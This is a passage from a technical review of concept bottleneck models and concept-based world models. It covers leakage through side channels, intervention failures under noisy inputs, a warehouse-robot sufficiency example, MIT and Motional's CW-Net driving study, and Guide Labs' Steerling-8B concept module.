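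Marcou and colleagues tackle a related problem, which is that a correction leaves the side channel untouched. Their model treats the logits of the named concepts and the extra units as jointly Gaussian, and estimates for each picture how they vary together. When someone changes the concept logits from their predicted means $\mu_c$ to $z_c$, the means of the extra units move from $\mu_r$ to

$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c - \mu_c),$$

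where $\Sigma_{cc}$ holds the covariances among the concepts and $\Sigma_{rc}$ those between the extra units and the concepts. For example, let an extra unit for "nobody there" have a logit of 3 and a covariance of −0.8 with "person", whose variance is 1. If a worker raises the "person" logit from −2 to 3, the extra unit falls by 4, to −1, and no longer contradicts the correction.

With 20 extra units and $L_{int}$, this model identified 68.2% of the birds without corrections and over 90% with all 22 concepts corrected. A linear predictor gets 84.9% from the true concepts alone, so the extra units carry some of the missing information. But the update works only if the model has learned the covariance. Marcou and colleagues note that a concept and an extra unit can vary together across pictures while their estimated covariance within each picture stays near zero. Correcting the concept then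 barely changes the extra unit.

### Explanations and proofs

Critics also object that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this claim cannot be tested until the critics define interpretability, and that the leaky bird model does as well as the leak-free one on the measures researchers normally use.

Those measures cover only part of the model. Concept AUC is computed on the 22 named units, so it would not change whatever the other 500 contained. Leakage scores can also miss part of the model, as the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters* showed. The weight comparison includes only the largest weights, but many small ones can add up. If the top five concepts each have a weight of 1 and the 500 extra units each have a weight of 0.1 and range from −1 to 1, the concepts can raise a species' score by 5 at most, while the extra units can lower it by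 50. The extra units may rarely all push the score in the same direction on real pictures, but a proof would have to rule that out.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete concept set cannot fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. This confuses the correct answer with the model's answer. "Four legs" and "long tail" do not determine whether an animal is a reptile, but they do determine the output of a model that uses only these two hard concepts and has no side channel. The model may misclassify many animals, but a person could check its output for all four combinations of the concepts and then predict its errors from them.

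A partial explanation can still be useful. A birdwatcher who learns that the model relied mostly on bill shape and breast colour can check both against the picture. Parisini and colleagues describe a case where a partial explanation would not be enough, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model has no concept for this, so it learns to encode information about spread in the values of the concepts it does have. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade may then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses. Benign leakage would keep this information out of the value that the doctor overwrites, but the doctor still could not see it or judge whether it was right.

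Espinosa Zarlenga accepts as legitimate the safety concerns that leakage encourages shortcuts and weakens interventions when conditions change, but sets them aside, mainly because shortcuts affect all neural networks. That is reasonable in a dispute about how to judge CBMs. However, it leaves these concerns unresolved, and they are the most important issue for a safety case.

### Leakage poisoning

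Some of the strongest evidence on that question comes from Espinosa Zarlenga's own earlier work. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested what happens to interventions when the pictures differ from the training data. They added black and white specks to up to 10% of the colour values in each picture, then corrected every concept. These are the results for birds with all 112 concepts:

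| Model, all concepts corrected | Clean pictures | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a side channel | 88.1% | 50.3% |

In the joint CBM, correcting every concept replaces the label predictor's entire input, so the noise can no longer affect the output. Correction does not change the side channel, which still computes its values from the noisy picture, and the label predictor has not learned to handle such values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. It also affects concept embedding models, because an intervention only selects between two vectors that the model has computed from the picture.

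They propose a minimum standard for any model that accepts corrections. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those true concepts, even on unfamiliar inputs. If a side channel causes a model to fail this test, the model is less accurate than one that ignores the image and uses only the corrected concepts.

Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, $\bar c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\bar c_i^{-}$ for "absent", which are the same for every picture. It then adds a remainder $r_i$ that depends on the picture:

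$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

$H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. If the model is completely unsure, with $\hat p_i = 0.5$, the entropy is 1 and the remainder disappears. At $\hat p_i = 0.99$, about 92% of it remains. The method relies on the observation that concept predictions usually become less certain on unfamiliar pictures. An extra loss trains the label predictor to work from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone, and training also drops remainders at random.

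MixCEM kept most of the benefit of leakage on clean pictures, with 74.5% accuracy on the 22-concept bird task, and responded much better to corrections on altered ones. When the researchers shrank the pictures to a quarter of their size and corrected all the concepts, MixCEM beat concept embedding models by up to about 20 percentage points. Without corrections, however, it was still unreliable on altered pictures. With noise in 5% of the colour values, its accuracy on the 22-concept task was 29.7%, against 24.1% for a concept embedding model.

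Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may not block the poisoning when a picture is so degraded that the expert cannot recognise the concept either. The method also depends on the encoder being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. An encoder that has learned to detect yellow vests may give "person" a probability of 0.02 for the visitor in the grey coat. The entropy is only 0.14 bits, so 86% of the remainder still reaches the label predictor, even though the model was not trained on this kind of input.

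## World models that predict through named concepts

The models described so far turn one input into one output. A world model predicts the next state of the environment, and a planner feeds that prediction back into the model to get the state after it. If the state consists of named concepts, those concepts must determine both the right decision and their own next values.

### Concepts as a state

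Let $C_t$ be the true concept values at time $t$, $A_t$ the action, and $X_t$ everything the encoder has received by then, which for a latent world model includes earlier frames and actions. The concepts are sufficient as a state if

$$I(C_{t+1}; X_t \mid C_t, A_t) \approx 0.$$

In words, someone who knows the current concepts and the action could not predict the next concepts any better by also watching the recordings.

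A concept set can be complete for a decision without predicting its own future values. The warehouse robot needs only "person in the aisle" to choose between driving and stopping now, but that concept poorly predicts who will be in the aisle a second later. "The shelf is bolted to the floor," by contrast, predicts its own future value perfectly but is useless for the decision. Engineers therefore have to start with the concepts in the safety rule and add others until the whole set predicts its own future values.

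Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set two requirements for a good latent world model. Its encoder should recover all the information about the state of the environment, and predicting from an encoded state should give the same result as encoding the state that actually follows. Designers of a concept state deliberately drop the first requirement, since nobody can list everything in a warehouse, but the second still applies. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider study deterministic environments. Where people move unpredictably, the model's predictions can match only the probabilities of the possible encoded next states.

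### The worker behind the shelf

Suppose the robot's state contains a single concept, "person in the aisle". Sometimes a worker is standing behind the end shelf, out of the camera's view, and may step out. The camera filmed the worker going there a few seconds ago, so the earlier frames contain this fact although the current frame does not. Here are some invented figures for moments when the aisle is empty:

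| Behind the shelf | Share of these moments | Chance of a person in the aisle at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 0% |
| A worker | 10% | 50% |

If an observer knows only that the aisle is empty, the probability of a person is 5%, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Watching the earlier frames as well reduces the average uncertainty to 0.1 bits, because the observer is then unsure only when there is a hidden worker. The conditional mutual information is the difference, 0.186 bits, so this concept is not sufficient.

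Joint training can reward the encoder for putting the missing fact into the named variable. Suppose the encoder gives "person" a score of 0 when nobody is behind the shelf and 0.1 when a worker is. Both scores correctly round to "no". The score of 0.1 adds 0.105 nats of concept loss in a tenth of the cases, or 0.0105 nats on average, but it lets the model cut its prediction loss by 0.186 bits (0.129 nats). The leak therefore lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 12.

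An analysis of concept values alone no longer describes this model. A verifier that lists the transitions between named states has one entry for an empty aisle, with a 5% chance of a person at the next step. But the model forecasts either 0% or 50% for an empty aisle, depending on a difference in scores that the list omits. Just after a worker has gone behind the shelf, the model forecasts 50%, ten times the listed probability.

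Correcting the concept makes the forecast worse. If an engineer replaces 0.1 with the true value, 0, the model loses its only record of the hidden worker, and the forecast drops from 50% to 0%.

Adding the concept "worker behind the end shelf" to fix this raises two problems. People cannot label it from a single frame, and it has to be predictable as well. Whether the worker is still there a moment later may depend on whether the far end of the shelf is blocked, which would need its own concept.

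Engineers can also leave the fact out and have the verifier assume that a person may always step into an empty aisle. This is safe whatever is behind the shelf, but the robot then has to drive slowly enough everywhere to stop within one step, which may make it too slow to be useful.

### Probabilities for hidden facts

The camera may not show whether the worker is still there. A standard solution is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything observed so far. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a known result that an exact belief state is enough to predict future observations and work out the best actions, if one knows how the environment changes, how it produces observations and what the agent is rewarded for.

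A concept layer that passes on probabilities resembles a belief state, but one probability per concept is not always enough. Suppose one worker is behind either shelf A or shelf B, with equal probability. A score of 0.5 for each shelf fits this case, but it also fits a case where each shelf is occupied independently and nobody is behind either one a quarter of the time. To distinguish the two cases, the layer would have to represent combinations of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept.

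Kim also notes that a state can predict observations well without supporting good decisions, and that a model trained only on observed transitions may not learn what other actions would have led to. This also limits the sufficiency condition. If the robot always stopped near the end shelf during data collection, the condition can hold on that data but fail when the robot drives past the shelf at full speed.

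### Concept bottleneck world models

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, puts a concept layer into DreamerV3, a latent world model that trains a policy on its own predictions. Dreamer's latent state has two parts. One part, $h_t$, is a memory that a recurrent network updates at every step, and the other, $z_t$, encodes the current image. In simplified form, the new model computes

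$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad e_t = G(h_t, z_t), \qquad \text{outputs} = f(e_t).$$

The concept layer $e_t$ holds $k+1$ vectors of $m$ numbers each. Each of the $k$ named concepts has one vector, built from "present" and "absent" vectors as in concept embedding models, and the last vector is an unnamed residual. The model uses $e_t$ to predict the image, the reward and whether the episode continues, and the policy uses it to choose an action.

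Balloch does not describe the memory update $F$ as passing through the concepts. A fact about a hidden worker can therefore stay in $h_t$ for as long as it is useful, so the model gains less from storing it under a wrong name. But this also means that the concepts and the residual at one step do not together determine the concepts at the next. Proving anything about a sequence of steps would require analysing $h_t$ and $z_t$, which are not made up of named concepts.

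Training minimises Dreamer's usual losses plus two new ones:

$$L = L_{Dreamer} + \beta_{con} L_{con} + \beta_{orth} L_{orth}.$$

$L_{con}$ is the concept loss. $L_{orth}$ is the average size of the inner product between the residual and each concept's embedding, so minimizing it pushes the residual towards right angles with the embeddings. The residual can still duplicate a concept. Suppose the vector for "mug" is $(1, 0)$ when a mug is present and $(-1, 0)$ when it is absent, while the residual is $(0, 1)$ when the mug is present and $(0, -1)$ when it is absent. The inner product is zero in both cases, but the residual carries the same information about the mug as the concept vector.

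The tests used a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. Balloch first trained the models on LIBERO-90, a collection of 90 such tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Because expert demonstrations show few mistakes, he added recordings of random movements. The models next learned one task by trial and error, then adapted to a changed version of it. Most concepts indicated whether a particular object was in the scene, and some described states such as "grasped". Concept labels were available at all three stages.

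Concept accuracy averaged 91.9% on held-out LIBERO-90 data, where objects are small and often hidden. If most objects are missing from most scenes, always predicting "absent" might score nearly as well.

Balloch also compared predicted images with real ones by eye and found the main objects were clear. This suggests that a lot of unnamed information passes through the layer. The concept "mug present" does not specify the mug's position, so a model that draws the mug in the right place must get that position from the concept vectors or the residual. Balloch expected the residual to hold facts such as whether an object is visible or the target of the task, but did not measure what it held.

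To find out what helped the model adapt, Balloch trained one version without concept labels or $L_{orth}$ and another with $L_{orth}$ only. When the target object changed, or something blocked or unblocked the arm's path, the model with concept labels adapted better than the two without them. When only the starting position of the object or the arm changed, all three did about equally well. Balloch attributes this to the layer capturing little about location without location labels. That explanation is somewhat at odds with the images drawn from the same layer.

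The concept vectors also changed less during adaptation when the model had concept labels, particularly for concepts unrelated to the change in the task. But these comparisons don't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because only one of the three models received labels. Balloch argues that predicting concepts without passing the output through them would not help adaptation, but the comparison did not include such a model. Balloch also made hypotheses about interventions, but the chapter gives no results for them.

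### Concept-grounded world models

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the unnamed state. Its encoder takes one image and gives every concept a truth value between 0 and 1 in every cell of a grid. In the harder of its games, Two Rooms, an agent has to avoid lava, step on a button to open a door, and reach a goal in the second room. The state for this game has 810 values, one for each of six concepts in each cell of a 9 by 15 grid.

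The model does not learn how this state changes. People write the transition rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One rule is

$$(\text{agent}_{1,2} \wedge \text{right} \wedge \neg\text{wall}_{1,3}) \rightarrow \text{next } \text{agent}_{1,3},$$

meaning that an agent who moves right into a free cell will be in that cell at the next step. To use the rules with values between 0 and 1, the researchers replace "and" with multiplication and "not $p$" with $1-p$. If the encoder gives the agent's position a value of 0.9 and the wall 0.2, the condition of this rule has a value of $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.72$.

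The encoder learns from whole trajectories, which are sequences of images and actions. It never sees a label for an individual concept. Each trajectory in Two Rooms comes with three yes-or-no labels, for whether the agent ever reached the goal, ever stepped on lava and ever opened the door. Each training step has five parts:

1. The encoder computes the truth values for every image in the trajectory.
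2. A first loss compares the value of a formula such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal" with the trajectory's label.
3. A second loss penalises broken constraints, for example that there is exactly one agent, or that an agent who tries to move right and stays put must have a wall or a closed door on its right.
4. A third loss applies the transition rules to each encoded state and compares the result with the encoding of the next image.
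5. During the first half of training, a fourth loss keeps the values from settling at 0 or 1 too early.

An encoder can satisfy the constraint "if the agent stays put, there is a wall" either by detecting the wall or by predicting that there is no agent anywhere. To prevent the second, the researchers block the training signal through the "if" part of such rules, so the rule can only change what the encoder predicts for the conclusion.

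With 3,200 training trajectories in Two Rooms, the full method reached an F1 score of 1.00 on the concepts, compared with 0.25 without the block and 0.63 without the fourth loss. In the simpler game, Ice Slider, seven of ten runs without the fourth loss still satisfied the constraints, and those seven recognised the concepts perfectly. So at least in that setting, an engineer could use the constraint loss to detect a failed run without any concept labels.

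Andreoni and colleagues compared their model with a linear probe, which makes this work unusually relevant to the choice between the two approaches. They fitted the probe to LeWorldModel, a neural world model, using the true concept values of the training trajectories. They also adapted LeWorldModel to keep a separate vector for each cell of the grid. The table shows F1 scores in Two Rooms for states encoded from an image and for states predicted 40 steps ahead:

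| Model | 3,200 trajectories, encoded | 3,200 trajectories, 40 steps ahead | 50 trajectories, encoded | 50 trajectories, 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-grounded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probe on adapted LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Probe on original LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

On single images, the probe on the adapted model was as good as the built-in concepts, though it needed far more labels. The concept-grounded model did better only on predicted states. It did not have to learn any dynamics, so that advantage comes from the rules that people supplied. A neural model with named concepts and learned transitions might have drifted just as much.

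Correct rules do not help if the starting state is wrong. NeSy-MM, an earlier model given the same rules and trajectory labels, scored 0.78 on encoded states and 0.75 after 40 steps.

To plan, the concept-grounded model encodes only the first image, then searches for the action sequence that makes "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible under the rules. In Ice Slider it solved every test puzzle, while LeWorldModel solved 69.1%, even though LeWorldModel received new images every five actions. In a variant of Two Rooms where the door opens and closes at every step once the agent has pressed the button, the concept-grounded model scored 94.9% and LeWorldModel scored 7.2%. Neither encoder had trained on this variant, but people had given the concept-grounded model the new rules, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to swap rules.

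The same variant breaks the sufficiency condition. A closed door stays closed if nobody has pressed the button yet, but may be about to open if somebody has. The concepts in the two situations can be identical. If both situations are equally common, the recordings add 1 bit of information about the door's next state. Andreoni and colleagues solved this with a rule that also uses the door's value at the previous step, so the state is two consecutive sets of concepts. Adding the concept "the button has been pressed" would also have worked.

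Fixed rules offer some protection against leakage because, as with a label predictor trained on true concepts, nothing after the encoder can learn to read a hidden code in the truth values. This protection depends on the rules being complete. Suppose the rules imply that people never appear out of nowhere, and a worker's shadow is visible just before the worker steps out. The encoder could then lower the third loss by reporting a person in the aisle one step too early.

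Andreoni and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, the dynamics are deterministic, a single image reveals the concepts, and the grid size is known in advance. None of these assumptions holds in the warehouse, where shelves can hide workers and nobody can write exact rules for where they walk next. They propose adding learned continuous variables or learning the missing rules, but warn that weaker knowledge may bring back reasoning shortcuts. They have tested the method only on small, tidy game images.

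### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional have tested a concept layer, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), on a real car. CW-Net outputs a path for the car to follow, so it is not a world model, but it shows what happens when a driving system has to use named concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert CW-Net into the middle of an existing neural planner. It predicts concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" from the planner's internal features, and the last part of the planner has to use them to choose the path.

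The planner's decisions therefore pass through the concepts. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers and a Motional employee, states in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final decision-making part acts only on these concepts. This distinguishes CW-Net from a probe, or from a language model that describes the car's behaviour afterwards.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, and also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners. Such a small difference could mean that the concepts are nearly complete for driving, or that they leak. Training a network to copy another planner can reward leakage.

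On a private track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The concept was false about the road but useful for understanding the planner, because it identified the mistake behind the stop. Such a concept is enough for a driver who wants to anticipate the car, but a proof that the car avoids stopped vehicles needs concepts that are true of the road.

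The car also stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. The concepts showed that it had not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. The driver became more careful around cyclists after learning this. The decision to brake did not pass through the concepts, so CW-Net's explanation covers the planner but not everything the car does.

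The track tests involved a professional safety driver. In larger online studies, people without special training watched real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the car would do. Tomov adds that the team used an early experimental planner with known gaps, so the explanations probably revealed more than they would have with a polished system. The studies also do not show that the bottleneck was necessary, since a probe that revealed the same phantom vehicle might have helped people just as much.

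### Testing a concept state

None of these publications reports measuring leakage. Balloch measured concept accuracy and how much the concept vectors changed, Andreoni and colleagues measured F1 scores and planning success, and the two accounts of CW-Net cover driving performance and people's predictions. A model could score well on all of these and still have leakage.

One could estimate $I(C_{t+1}; X_t \mid C_t, A_t)$ with Makonnen and colleagues' two-classifier method. One classifier would predict the next concepts from the true current concepts and the action, and the other would also use the recordings. As before, an estimate near zero would be weak evidence.

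Conditional mutual information is an average, so even a true value near zero can hide a rare but dangerous case. Suppose a worker is behind the shelf in 0.1% of the moments with an empty aisle, instead of 10%. The conditional mutual information falls from 0.186 to about 0.005 bits. But when a worker is hidden there, a model that uses only the concept predicts a person with a probability of 0.05%, while the real probability is 50%.

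Tests that target such cases are more informative. Kim recommends hiding objects from view, returning to places seen earlier and giving cues that matter only later, and warns against assuming that a model tracks the state of the world because it recognizes the current frame well. For the warehouse, an engineer could run the model with the same action on two recordings that end with the same true concept values, where a worker has just gone behind the shelf in only one of them. If the forecasts differ, the model is using information beyond the true concepts. If they are the same, it has no record of the worker. A concept-grounded model would give the same forecast for both recordings because its encoder receives only the last image, but a concept bottleneck world model could give different forecasts through its memory $h_t$.

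An engineer would also have to repeat such tests as the robot's behaviour changes. Delgrange describes bisimulation metrics, which bound how far a simplified state's transition probabilities and rewards can differ from the real ones. Current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. A robot that learns a new route enters situations the data does not cover, so Delgrange proposes recalculating the error while the robot operates and restricting its plans wherever the error is too large.

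## Language models built around a concept layer

Most of the models described so far classify images or play small games, and few have more than a couple of hundred named concepts. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it, and the training and performance figures are the company's own.

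Steerling-8B learns by predicting missing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by filling in masked tokens in any order within blocks of 64, whereas most language models write strictly from left to right.

### How Guide Labs labelled the text

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work in three stages:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and gave each about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing-techniques".
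2. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. A language model rejected incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added 126 labels for such things as tone.
3. A small classifier learned to assign the labels, then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

Another language model rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5. The labels from the second stage averaged 3.50, and the classifier's labels for new passages averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counts a 2 as a success because a 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

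People also rated how well the names of 34 concepts matched the words most typical of the passages given each label. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The ratings are good evidence that the names suit the groups of passages, but they do not test whether a label is right for a particular passage.

### The concept module

The concept module sits between the main network and the final layer. For each position in the text, the network computes a list of numbers, $h$, and the module splits it into three parts:

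$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

Here $k_i$ is the predicted probability of labelled concept $i$, and $K_i$ is a vector that the model has learned for it. The second part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about 101,000 concepts that have no labels and that the model discovers in training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the score of each candidate token $y$ also splits exactly into three:

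$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ holds the final layer's weights for that token.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the module as one that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The formula does not support this, and Steerling-8B is in effect a model with two side channels. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to $h$, so in ordinary use the final layer receives the same numbers it would without the module.

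The module does make a difference when someone edits a concept. If $k_i$ changes while $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ keep their old values, every token's score changes by a known amount. (If the software recomputed $\varepsilon$ after the edit, the parts would add up to $h$ again and nothing would change.)

The discovered concepts get their meaning only after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets each concept by looking at the tokens it promotes most, so the link between a concept and its meaning is as post-hoc as it is for a probe.

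### Training the labelled concepts

A label applies to a whole passage, while the model predicts concepts token by token. The concept loss therefore combines the predictions for the masked tokens into a probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

If a passage has 100 masked tokens and each gives "sports" a probability of 0.03, the combined probability is about 0.95. It is also 0.95 if one token gives "sports" a probability of 0.95 and the rest give it zero. The labels therefore do little to constrain which tokens carry the concept, and the model can encode other information in how it spreads the probability across them.

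Two further losses train the unlabelled part. One pushes $\hat u$ towards what remains of $h$ after subtracting the true labelled concepts. The other penalises correlation between $\hat u$ and $\hat k$.

Madsen and colleagues also tried to prevent leakage by replacing predicted concepts with true ones during training, as independent training does. They always did this at first, then less often, down to half the time in the main training run. In a second phase they reduced it to zero to match how people use the model, which left ordinary joint training, and that can reward leakage.

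### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an edit will change the output, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for such edits.
- Interpretation: each variable's description is accurate.
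- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

They treat leakage as a failure of interpretation. If a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender, the label is incomplete even if the variable's contribution to the output is exactly right.

They track the module with four measures:

| Measure | After main training | After second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
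| Correlation penalty between labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Share of token scores from labelled and unlabelled concepts together | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The concept loss is very low mainly because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In one test, Guide Labs' classifier assigned about eight labels per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

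The share of 0.876 is also easy to misread. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* cites a similar figure, over 84%, as a sign that the model does not just use the residual. But the figure combines the labelled concepts with the 101,000 unlabelled ones, so it does not give the labelled concepts' share. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%, although the net score comes entirely from the residual.

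None of the four measures leakage in the labelled concepts.

Exact agreement also holds only for edits inside the module. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the network's activations in several earlier layers, and the later layers then recompute all three parts. The side channels can then adjust to the edit, but the module's simple sum no longer predicts the effect.

In a test on 72 concepts, a language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The second phase included some training on steering, which raised steering's scores to 1.25 and 1.06.

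### The cost in performance

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion in the second phase. It compared the model with six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the six averaged 57.8%. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after Steerling-8B was trained to follow instructions. It scored 33.6%, while five other instruction-trained models averaged 45.4%.

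These comparisons do not isolate how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text. Madsen and colleagues did train smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that the performance loss does not grow with scale. This evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret for the smallest models, because the fixed list of concepts takes up so much of them. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4% of Steerling-8B.

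The residual was hard to give up. In a smaller test, removing it made the model enough worse that Guide Labs kept it.

### Steerling and Qwen on medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, made one of the few direct comparisons between a built-in concept layer and post-hoc methods. They asked Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, whether each of 400 medical cases needed urgent attention. Doctors had written 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real patient messages. Doctors judged 144 of the 400 to be hazards.

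Steerling-8B detected 51 hazards (35%) and Qwen detected 65 (45%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen encodes far more than its answers show. They report no such probe for Steerling-8B, so the study does not show which model's internal variables better distinguish hazards from harmless cases.

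The probe's score is less impressive than it looks. A probe that only distinguished doctor-written cases from real messages would already have an AUROC of about 0.83, because 66% of the doctor-written cases were hazards, compared with 6% of the real messages.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal values. In Steerling-8B they overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard, and counted results on the doctors' cases only. In Qwen they tried three methods:

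- A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features. They raised the features most associated with hazards.
- Activation patching, which here meant pushing the activations in one layer from the pattern typical of missed hazards towards that of detected ones.
- A steering vector, also the average difference between detected and missed hazards, but added at the layer where the probe worked best and at strengths up to 10.

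| Model and change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to high typical values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
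| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Only the strong steering vector corrected more cases than it made wrong. In Steerling-8B, hazard concepts worked no better than random ones, and setting them to 0 did about as much as setting them high. The results resemble what would happen if the model answered again at random with the same success rate. It had detected 36% of the hazards in these cases, so random answers at that rate would have corrected 36% of its misses and lost 64% of its detections, close to the figures for random concepts.

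This is poor evidence that post-hoc methods are better in general, because the comparison involved too many other differences. The models had different training data and designs, and Qwen had been tuned to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also computed Qwen's steering vector from the same hazards they tested it on, but chose Steerling's concepts without using the case being tested. The table covers only hazards, so a change that made a model call everything urgent would look perfect.

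The edits to Steerling-8B were unusual too. Basu and colleagues describe all its concepts as medical, but Guide Labs says only 8% are. Basu and colleagues overwrote concept values inside the module, while Guide Labs steers through earlier layers. An ordinary intervention on a CBM replaces wrong concept values with true ones, but they could not do this because they had no true values for the 20 concepts. The study still shows that a model can have a named, editable variable without giving people a useful way to correct it.

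The test of the sparse autoencoder was also weak. The autoencoder learned 16,384 features from only 62,662 token activations, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse.

### A loss or an architecture

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set out three conditions for a model that people can understand. Each concept value must rise and fall with a person's judgement of the concept, the output must depend only on the concepts, and the rule from concepts to output must be simple enough to follow.

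Designers can build the last two conditions into a model's architecture, as in a CBM with a linear label predictor. But every concept-based model in Barbiero and colleagues' survey enforces the meaning of its concepts through a loss, if at all. Training with a loss encourages correct values on the training data but doesn't guarantee them on other data. Barbiero and colleagues rate CBMs and probes the same on this condition because both learn their concepts from labelled examples.

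They propose a way to build the meaning in. Take pairs of examples that a person has ranked, such as a rounder and a less round object, and let each row of a matrix $D$ be the difference between the two objects' internal descriptions. The concept value is then

$$c(z) = \theta \cdot z, \qquad \theta = D^\top (D D^\top + \epsilon I)^{-1} \mathbf{1},$$

where $z$ describes an object, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Their proof covers the pairs used to compute $\theta$, provided that the differences are linearly independent. It says nothing about new objects. The result is a linear formula fitted to labelled examples, much like a linear probe, so it can make the same yellow-vest mistake.

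Barbiero and colleagues count Steerling-8B among the models whose architecture makes the output depend only on the concepts. This seems inconsistent with the model's residual, which feeds the final layer. Perhaps they mean the part of the model that remains when the residual is switched off.

### What passes through the residual

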